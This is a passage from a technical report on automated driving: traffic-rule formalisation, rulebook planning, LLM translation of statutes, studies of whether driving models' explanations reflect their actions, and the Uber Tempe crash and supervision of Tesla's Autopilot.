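More than a third of the vehicles failed the distance rule even though it assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is generous to a human driver. At least as many would have failed with a reaction time of one second. The recordings are only several seconds long, and a vehicle fails a rule by breaking it once, so fewer vehicles would pass over a whole journey.

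Nearly all the vehicles that broke a rule broke only one. The violation rates in the table add up to 65.3%, so 34.7% of vehicles would have obeyed every rule if none had broken more than one, and the actual figure is close to that. This is probably because drivers speed when the road is clear and follow too closely in traffic.

A high compliance rate can mean only that a rule seldom applied. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff found that about 90% of vehicles recorded at two German intersections obeyed the stop-sign rule. But most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, and the formula counts those as compliant. If 20% had passed one, for example, half of those would have broken the rule. Many drivers rolled slowly over the line or stopped just beyond it. The researchers also tested each formula on small artificial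 scenes, because the recordings might not contain the situation the rule covers.

Results from elsewhere vary widely. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a dataset from six Chinese intersections, reports a red-light running rate of 18.06% for motor vehicles at one site in Chongqing, and a rate of 52.86% at another for crossing a solid line before the stop line. Its labels come from automatic rules, and nobody has yet audited them thoroughly. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 2% of road users crossed a solid line in each of four other datasets. It also found recorded speeds of almost 100 m/s in one of those datasets, which must be measurement errors.

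The way a traffic rule is formalised can produce false violations. The monitor in *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) required cars at an intersection to follow a circular arc with no tolerance for deviation, so it reported many violations of the lane rule. Engineers need to rule out such errors before concluding that drivers broke the rule. But a planner that learns by imitating recorded drivers will probably copy some real violations, and Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering the data first.

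### Open terms

Legislators often leave terms open on purpose. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that courts must be able to judge a case despite a lack of evidence, whereas an automated vehicle records the traffic around it and can apply a much more exact rule. But someone must first define the open terms precisely enough for the vehicle to apply them.

For intersections, Maierhofer and colleagues had to define when one car "endangers" another whose path it crosses. Under their definition, it does so if it makes the other car brake, which they detect as a slowdown of at least 1 m/s² within 15 metres. It also does so if it is in the area where the paths cross when the other car will arrive within one second, or if it enters that area less than half a second after the other car has left. At a stop sign, a car must stand still for three seconds, less than a metre from the line, so a driver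 who stops for two seconds and looks carefully both ways breaks their rule but probably not the law. They set all these values themselves, after studying court decisions and consulting lawyers.

"Reasonable care" is harder to formalise than "endanger" because it covers situations that nobody has listed. An engineer can write formulas for situations that courts have already ruled on, but a new one may match no formula, and the monitor will then report no violation. The intersection rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and blocked views, where a careful driver differs most from one who merely follows the rules. Until a regulator or court adopts the numbers in a formula, they are the legal opinion of whoever wrote it. Clear wording doesn't guarantee compliance, as Waymo's repeated violations of Texas's school-bus law show.

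### Rules that conflict

If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid line, a car that treats every traffic rule as absolute will wait behind the van indefinitely. Allowing the car to break rules requires specifying which ones and how badly, a question that Bonnefon and colleagues left to lawmakers. A chapter in *Autonomes Fahren* frames this as a choice between treating traffic law as a constraint on the planner and treating it as a cost.

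*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule in a "rulebook" is a function that measures how badly a path violates that rule. A speed-limit rule could count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. A rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. The rulebook ranks the rules, and a lower rule affects the choice between paths only when they violate the higher rules equally.

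In one of their examples, a car can take four paths when it meets an obstacle.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| C | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| D | No | Yes | No | Longest |

If avoiding blockage ranks highest and path length lowest, A comes last and C is better than D. The choice between B and C depends on whether staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle. A rulebook can leave these two rules unranked, which lets a national authority set the important priorities while developers decide the rest. Ideally, Censi and colleagues would have national regulation set the priorities after a public discussion.

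If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross a double line", a car will cross the line to avoid an obstacle. The ranking is more controversial when another car is coming the other way. Censi and colleagues show that a company can rank avoiding collisions for which its car is at fault above avoiding other collisions, so that the car hits the obstacle in its own lane. That may well be the better choice here, but a strict ranking would also put avoiding a minor collision for which the car is at fault above avoiding a fatal one for which it is not. This would be hard to reconcile with section 1e(2) of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which, as TU Braunschweig (2023) explains, requires an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system to consider the importance of the interests at stake. The Act gives human life the highest priority.

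Strict ranking also handles uncertainty poorly. The published rulebook scores outcomes as if they were certain. If a developer replaced each outcome with its expected value, a tiny reduction in collision risk would justify crossing any number of solid lines. A real planner therefore needs a threshold below which it ignores a risk, and the ranking doesn't provide one.

The main alternative to a strict ranking is to weight the violations and add them up, much as Chan and colleagues did with perception errors. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that suitable weights depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misinterpret. They keep the strict ranking but make it easier to compute by rounding each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combining the levels into a single number.

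Suppose each violation is rounded to one of ten levels, from 0 to 9, and the rules in order of rank concern collisions, lane-keeping and delay. A path with levels 0, 3 and 7 becomes 037, and one with levels 1, 0 and 0 becomes 100. The planner picks the lowest number, so it chooses the first path, and no amount of delay can outweigh a collision. (The actual method uses binary digits.) The drawback is that two violations that round to the same level count as equal.

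### Translating statutes with language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and laws differ between countries and change over time, so researchers have tried to automate the work with language models. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that TR2MTL, a system using GPT-4, translated traffic rules into temporal logic with 72.91% accuracy.

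Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line and asked for code in Prolog, a logic programming language. They compared three methods:

- From rules rewritten in simplified English, with 19 worked examples in the prompt, it translated 11 of 20 correctly (55%).
- From the original wording, also with 19 examples, it translated 12 correctly (60%).
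- With no examples, but with instructions to identify who may do what, describe the scene and only then write the code, it translated 15 correctly (75%).

The third method did better than the second on four rules and worse on one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the mistakes would be hard to notice. For example, the second method's output had "and" instead of "or" in a rule about lanes for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers from starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.

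GPT-4.1 is old, and current models would probably make fewer such errors, but a better model can't resolve open terms by itself. GPT-4.1 often translated them into predicates such as "safe distance" without defining what counts as safe, and Zin and colleagues note that a model needs outside data or policy decisions to set such a threshold. A model that made up a number might be worse, because the code would look finished and a reviewer might not realise that the number had no legal basis.

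A vehicle also has to identify which provisions apply where it is. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labels each with the situations it covers, using 227 tags such as "T-intersection". Its system retrieves a provision only if all the provision's tags fit the scene. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then extracts what the vehicle must and must not do.

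The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, here measures how many words the output shares with an expert's answer. The system scored 0.733 for obligations and 0.772 for prohibitions, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternatives. This is a large improvement, but shared words are a weak test of legal accuracy, since "reduce speed to 60 km/h" scores 0.8 when the correct answer is "reduce speed to 40 km/h".

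### Making a learned planner obey

Jian and colleagues also used their rules to monitor 20 automated vehicles from research institutions at a Chinese driving competition. The vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic. 85% of them crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly to road users such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians at crossings. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the figures don't measure how often these vehicles break the law in normal driving. Jian and colleagues suggest that many of the systems treat other road users only as physical objects and don't represent who has priority.

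One way to improve compliance is to check the planner's decisions while the vehicle drives and correct those that would break a rule. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma and Yu, 2023) reports that such a system raised overall compliance from 13.85% to 84.46% and eliminated "active violations".

Developers can also build the rules into the learned model. A diffusion planner starts with a random path and refines it step by step until it resembles the driving in its training data. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) notes that earlier diffusion planners mostly applied rules after training, by steering the refinement towards compliant paths. Its own planner applies them during training. Each rule must therefore be a smooth function of the path, so that the training program can calculate how a small change in the path would increase or reduce the violation. A rule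 that only classifies paths as legal or illegal doesn't provide this information, which is another reason to measure violations by degree, as rulebooks do.

Training makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out, so a separate check is still necessary. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of leaving traffic rules implicit and scattered through a vehicle's software. They want the rules stated explicitly in one place, with formal methods to ensure that the vehicle follows them. An inspector could then read the rules, and when the law changes, a developer could update them without retraining the model.

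Althoff and colleagues also write that compliance "can be fully controlled" unless other road users break the rules. That holds only if the vehicle perceives its surroundings correctly. A monitor determines whether another road user is "in front" or in the "same lane" from the objects and lane markings that the perception software detects, so if the software misses a cyclist, the monitor misses any violation involving that cyclist. If the vehicle uses an end-to-end model that doesn't output objects, the monitor needs a separate perception system, with its own training data and labelling errors.

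## Explanations given by learned driving systems

A traffic-rule monitor can show that a car crossed a solid line, but not why. A passenger may want to know the reason, and an investigator certainly will after a crash. IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, turns the principle of transparency into levels that an assessor can check. Some learned driving systems now produce explanations that seem to reach the higher levels, but recent tests suggest that these explanations may have little influence on what the car does.

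### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 covers autonomous systems of all kinds. It defines transparency as passing on honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, in a form the recipient can understand. Different people need different information, so the standard distinguishes five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers in legal proceedings. Each group has its own transparency scale from 0 to 5.

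| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Information on how the system works, with examples of its behaviour |
| 2 | Interactive training for rehearsing particular situations |
| 3 | On request, a short explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, a short explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

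An assessor scores each group separately by checking whether the system has the feature required for each level. Suppose a robotaxi has a "Why did we stop?" button that answers "Waiting for a pedestrian", but passengers cannot ask what the car would do if a child ran into the road. It reaches Level 3 for passengers, but it could still score 0 for accident investigators if it stores nothing they can use.

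This solves much of the problem with the requirement "the vehicle shall be transparent", because a developer can now specify to whom the vehicle must be transparent and about what. But an assessor can confirm that the button works without finding out whether the pedestrian caused the stop. A false answer would also weaken an ethics argument such as Porter and colleagues' PRAISE, in which transparency supports the other claims.

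### Ways to explain a learned model

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. If a car brakes and the brightest patch covers a pedestrian, an engineer has a useful hint that the pedestrian may have triggered the braking. The map doesn't show which features of that patch mattered, and few passengers could interpret one in a moving car.

Engineers can also build a system that produces readable intermediate outputs, such as the object list from the fast component of Waymo's model. But if the car hits a cyclist who is on the list, an investigator still has to find out why the planner didn't react.

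Explanations in words are the easiest for passengers to use. They come from vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output both text and a path for the car. Researchers working on explaining end-to-end driving have increasingly turned to these models, partly because the text appears before the path and so looks like the reasoning behind it.

### Plausible answers without images

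A model can give a sensible answer about a street without using the picture of it. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, which contains 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The questions cover what nearby road users are doing, what they will do next, how the car should respond and how it will move. The researchers tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, motion blur or a failed camera, and no visual information.

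Damaging the images lowered people's scores much more than models' scores. On questions about what road users were doing, people's average score fell from 47.7 to 38.3, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 35. Written explanations earn points, and the human participants did not give any, so only the changes in score are comparable. Several models did almost as well when the images were entirely black. The table gives their accuracy on multiple-choice questions with three options, where guessing would score about 33%. People scored 93.3% with clean images.

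| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

The questions specify which camera shows an object and where it is in the image, so a model that has learned how traffic usually moves can guess answers without seeing the image. In DriveLM, the dataset from which Xie and colleagues took their questions, "going straight" is the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own movement. They rebalanced the answers so that this guess would be right less often. But they also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single image, and may have included some that it could answer without any image.

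Some models gave more cautious answers when the question mentioned the damage. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on these questions fell by about 20 percentage points on average, partly because it answered that it could not tell, although that answer is better for a car with a failed camera.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may use images better. The test is still worth repeating on any system that explains itself, because it is easy to black out the cameras and check whether the explanations change.

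### Rewarding agreement between reason and action

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that generates a short reason before it plans a path. For example, it might output that the car should move slightly right to avoid construction barriers. A diffusion planner then uses this reason, the images and the car's recent motion to produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The reason is therefore an input to the plan, unlike a caption added afterwards.

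To train the model, NVIDIA needed reasons for the decisions drivers made in recorded human driving. Annotators first watched the two seconds before a decision and marked whatever might have influenced it. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence connecting it to what they had marked. This order stopped them from citing, for example, a pedestrian who only appeared later. Models such as GPT-5 labelled further clips in a similar way, and the full dataset has 700,000 video segments.

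Observers wrote the labels without asking the drivers, so each label gives an observer's account of why a driver probably slowed down. A model trained on these labels learns to produce reasons that an observer would find convincing.

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A large language model scored each reason from 0 to 5 against the reference. Another score measured whether the reason agreed with the planned path. To calculate it, a program translated the path into simple motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracted the intended behaviour from the reason, and gave 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise. The results below are for a small version of the model.

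| Training | Grade for reasons (0–5) | Agreement (0–1) | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Also rewarded for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Also rewarded for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Also rewarded for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for the quality of its explanations, their quality score rose by almost half, but they matched the car's behaviour less well. An assessor who read only the explanations would have preferred this model to the earlier one.

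Agreement scores also depend on how a program interprets the text. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of language-model agents outside driving, found that one model appeared to act against its conclusion in 26.4% of cases when a program searched its free text for that conclusion. When the model had to put its decision after an explicit tag, the figure was 0.7%. The program had often picked up an option that the text mentioned only in passing. NVIDIA's measure counts a reason as a disagreement if its program cannot interpret it, so part of the rise from 0.62 to 0.85 could reflect clearer wording.

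### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose a car approaches a red light, outputs "stopping for the red light" and stops. The text and the action are both correct and agree with each other, but the network may have produced them from the images by separate routes. Similarly, the words of a passenger who reads road signs aloud will usually match what the driver does next without influencing it.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. An annotator compared the reasons an Alpamayo model gave in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, the model often planned a more accurate path even in scenes where its reason was no better or was worse.

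Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links between the image, the description of the scene, the justification, the decision and the path. Using its scores as a reward raised measured faithfulness by 4% compared with rewarding agreement alone. They also proved that passing such checks is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness in their strict sense, because a model can produce a perfectly consistent explanation and still compute its path some other way.

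To find out whether a model's stated reason affects its plan, a researcher has to change only the reason. If the researcher replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" and keeps the images, speed and random numbers the same, a model that follows its reasons should plan a right turn. The experiment also needs controls in which the researcher puts the model's own text back unchanged, which should have no effect, or paraphrases it, which should have very little.

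### Rewriting the reason

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment at Uber. Of their three models, ORION had the best overall agreement between text and action, ranging from 74% to 100% depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. They then took a text that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road.

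| Text inserted into ORION | Steps with a shorter planned distance | Average change in distance over 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Original text from a braking scene | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| Same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected the path, but apparently not through its meaning. Putting the words in random order made the text meaningless but left its effect almost unchanged, and a single repeated word nearly doubled the effect. A simple test that only deleted the text and checked whether the path changed would have missed this.

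Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, produced plans that matched its own text less often but changed according to the text's meaning. On an empty road, a reason about a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a reason about a stopped car at every step, the vehicle had fallen 20 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. They consider these effects upper bounds because Alpamayo was trained on data from real roads, and the simulator's unfamiliar images probably made it rely more on the text.

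In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with real driving data. They deleted each model's reason or rewrote it with a different decision, then measured how much more the planned path moved than it did when the reason was only paraphrased. They also blanked the cameras to give a sense of scale for these shifts. They then checked whether a model that stated "left" or "right" in its unedited text planned a path that ended on that side.

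| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Stated side matched the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| ORION (other data) | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |

AutoVLA nearly always drove in the direction its text stated, but putting a new decision in the text changed its path less than removing the text did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the new decision, but matched its own stated direction less than half the time. Agreement between a model's text and its path is therefore a separate property from the text's influence on the path.

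The figure of 71 out of 155 probably makes Alpamayo-1.5 look worse than it is. Many of its manoeuvres to the left or right are small, temporary moves around an obstacle. Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended, by which time the car may have returned to the middle of its lane or followed a bend the other way.

Alpamayo-1.5 is more sensitive to meaning than the Alpamayo-R1 version that Manalu and colleagues tested, but the comparison can't isolate the cause. Only the newer model was trained with reinforcement learning, but Nguyen and colleagues report that it also has a stronger language backbone and more training data.

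Even Alpamayo-1.5's reasons seem to have little effect on its planned speed. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed the model's inputs one at a time in 120 recorded drives. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed how far along the road the model planned to travel roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping in another reason had the smallest effect. Many of the new reasons may have implied much the same speed as the originals, which would make the swap a weak test. In a separate simulation, they turned a stopped car eight metres ahead sideways across the lane. The share of the model's reasons that were for stopping rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance it planned to travel grew by 0.41 metres.

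### Removing the cause

Under the strict definition of faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues use, the images must not be able to override the decision stated in the car's text. Perfect faithfulness in this sense would be dangerous because it would remove a safeguard. If the text wrongly described the road as clear, the planner should still brake for a pedestrian in the images.

An explanation can be faithful in a more practical sense if it gives the real cause of the action, whether or not the text itself influenced that action. Researchers can test this by changing the scene. If the car's explanation for braking is a pedestrian, it should no longer brake when the pedestrian is removed from the scene.

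Manalu and colleagues tried this with software that erases an object from every camera image, along with its shadow and reflections. In more than 400 cases, they removed objects that three of the models had named in their reasons. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which shows that this part of the text depends on the images. The planned paths responded less reliably. In one case, the text changed from moving right around a truck to moving left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

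A developer could turn the idea into a requirement, as in this invented example:

The tester selects 59 recorded scenes in which the system plans to brake and its explanation names one object. When the tester erases that object and changes nothing else, the system must no longer plan to brake in any of the scenes. When the tester erases a different object of similar size, the system must still plan to brake.

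The number 59 comes from the same 95% threshold as in the annotation example. The scenes must contain no other reason to brake. If a pedestrian is crossing where the car has a red light, the car should brake even after the pedestrian disappears, and the explanation would fail the test unfairly. The scenes must also begin before the car slows down, because a model that relies on its recent speed, as Alpamayo-1.5 does, may otherwise keep braking whatever the images show.

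Level 4 of IEEE 7001 is harder still, because the system has to explain what it would do in a situation that hasn't happened. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) put 7,285 questions about causes to 13 models, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model, a general one called Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same kind of language backbone, scored 36.9%, although some of its errors may be answers in the wrong format.

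Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths (−0.1). The questions are about a car driven by a human, not the model's own behaviour, so they test Level 4 only indirectly. But a passenger who asks "What would you do if the light turned red?" needs an answer that predicts the car's driving, and a model's skill at answering such questions evidently doesn't show whether its answers will do that.

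### What explanations do for people

In experiments, explanations help people if they come at the right time and contain the right information. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) put drivers in a simulator with automatic braking and announced the braking in advance. Drivers drove poorly when the message gave only the action, such as "The car is braking". They drove better when it gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and they preferred these messages. Giving both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings.

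*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulator study of 32 people in which explanations were associated with higher trust when they came before the car acted, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), 232 people saw simulated drives with correct and incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered their opinion of the car's driving ability, even though the driving was identical.

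People can notice an error in an explanation only if it conflicts with something they see. A passenger will distrust "Obstacle ahead" on an empty road. If there is an obstacle but the car brakes for another reason, the explanation looks right and will probably raise trust as much as a faithful one. User studies can therefore show whether an explanation is clear and well timed, but a developer who relied on trust ratings could end up with a car that people trust more than they should.

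### Explaining or testing

Regulators have also raised these doubts. In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end systems to the UN working group on automated driving. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan sees advantages in such systems, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. But it also finds that there is limited insight into how the system makes decisions, and that it is difficult to reproduce the system's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

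Reproducing a decision depends partly on keeping the right data. Alpamayo's planner starts from random noise, so the same images can lead to different paths. Manalu and colleagues therefore used the same random seed, the number that determines the noise, in both halves of each comparison. If a car stored the seed, the model version and the full sensor data, an investigator could rerun the decision. That is far more data than an ordinary crash data recorder keeps. The investigator could then erase a pedestrian or change the speed and see whether the decision changes, without relying on the system's own explanation.

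One reply to Japan's first concern is that authorities should care less about explanations and more about behaviour. Cercola and colleagues offer a good argument for this. They simulated 24 situations in which a car ahead stopped and Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake, and it hit the car in 13 of them. In related tests, the model's text had often identified the obstacle correctly, so its explanations would have reassured a reader. When the researchers fed the stopped car's exact position into the path planner, there were no collisions, which shows that the model could brake.

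Standard tests on recorded drives can easily miss such a fault. Human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle at speed, so the recordings contain few examples, and a model can score well by maintaining the car's current speed. Cercola and colleagues therefore recommend testing with pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether the hazard is present. A regulator could set a threshold for such a test today, and it would apply equally to a system that outputs no reasons.

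Behaviour tests can also be misleading. When Cercola and colleagues repeatedly fed another model, VaVAM, the same frame, its planned paths stopped running into obstacles, but only because they had become too short to reach them. A collision test therefore also has to check that the car makes progress. Someone injured in a situation that nobody tested will still want to know why the car didn't stop, however many scenarios it has passed.

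## Human supervision from the driver's seat: the Tempe crash and Tesla's Autopilot

When a driving system makes a mistake that no test revealed, the last safeguard is often a person in the driver's seat. Developers pay people to do this job in prototypes, while carmakers that sell driver assistance leave it to their customers. A trained operator was supervising an Uber test vehicle when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) depend on owners whom nobody has selected or trained for the task. Both arrangements nominally provide human oversight, but in both, people stopped watching the road.

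### The last six seconds in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

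| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
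| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never identified that she was crossing. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not use her earlier movement to predict her path. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changes. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four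 seconds before the original moment of impact.

Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist, the same "ghost braking" that SMIRK's developers tried to limit. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very sudden increase in braking, the software suppressed the braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car travelled almost 19 metres during that second, and the operator received no alert that the delay had begun. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

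Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. With that system off, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

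### An operator whom nobody checked

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

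Lack of training doesn't explain this. The operator had completed a three-week course, which included closed-track exercises with moving dummies, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had given her a performance award. Its rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake.

Uber could have checked whether operators followed these rules, since every car had a camera pointed at the operator. Managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash.

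In autumn 2017 Uber had also removed the second person from each car, who sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made the notes easier to enter, and having one operator per car let Uber put more cars on the road. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed the television show.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing factors that resulted from Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

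Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She does not quite fit Porter and colleagues' description of a "moral crumple zone", because she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. However, the people who removed her colleague from the car and did not watch the recordings of her could also have prevented it.

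When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

### Why attention fades

Psychologists call poor monitoring of a system that usually works "automation complacency." The NTSB points out that people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. Better driving software can therefore make the person supervising it less reliable.

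*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) demonstrated complacency in a flight simulator. The 24 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied.

An experiment with real cars is more troubling because the drivers were looking at the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driving system on a test track. After about half an hour, the car approached a stationary car or a large bag in its lane and did not react. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor a clear explanation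 of the system's limits prevented the crashes. Some drivers evidently saw the obstacle and expected the car to avoid it.

Other experiments measure how quickly drivers take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers facing no urgent hazard took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system designed for the average takeover time would leave many drivers without enough time.

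Most of these times are measured from a request to take over, so they apply when the system detects that it needs help. In Tempe the only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. A supervisor usually has to notice the hazard, realise that the system won't respond and then act, all without a prompt. The 2.7-second average is of little use for judging the second step, which is where the drivers in the test-track experiment seem to have failed.

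### Steering-wheel torque as a measure of attention

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. For years, Tesla judged whether owners were supervising this Level 2 system mainly by measuring torque, the small twisting force that a hand applies to the steering wheel. If the sensor detected too little, the car displayed a warning, then sounded an alarm and eventually switched Autosteer off. In 2021 Tesla also began using a camera above the mirror to check where drivers were looking.

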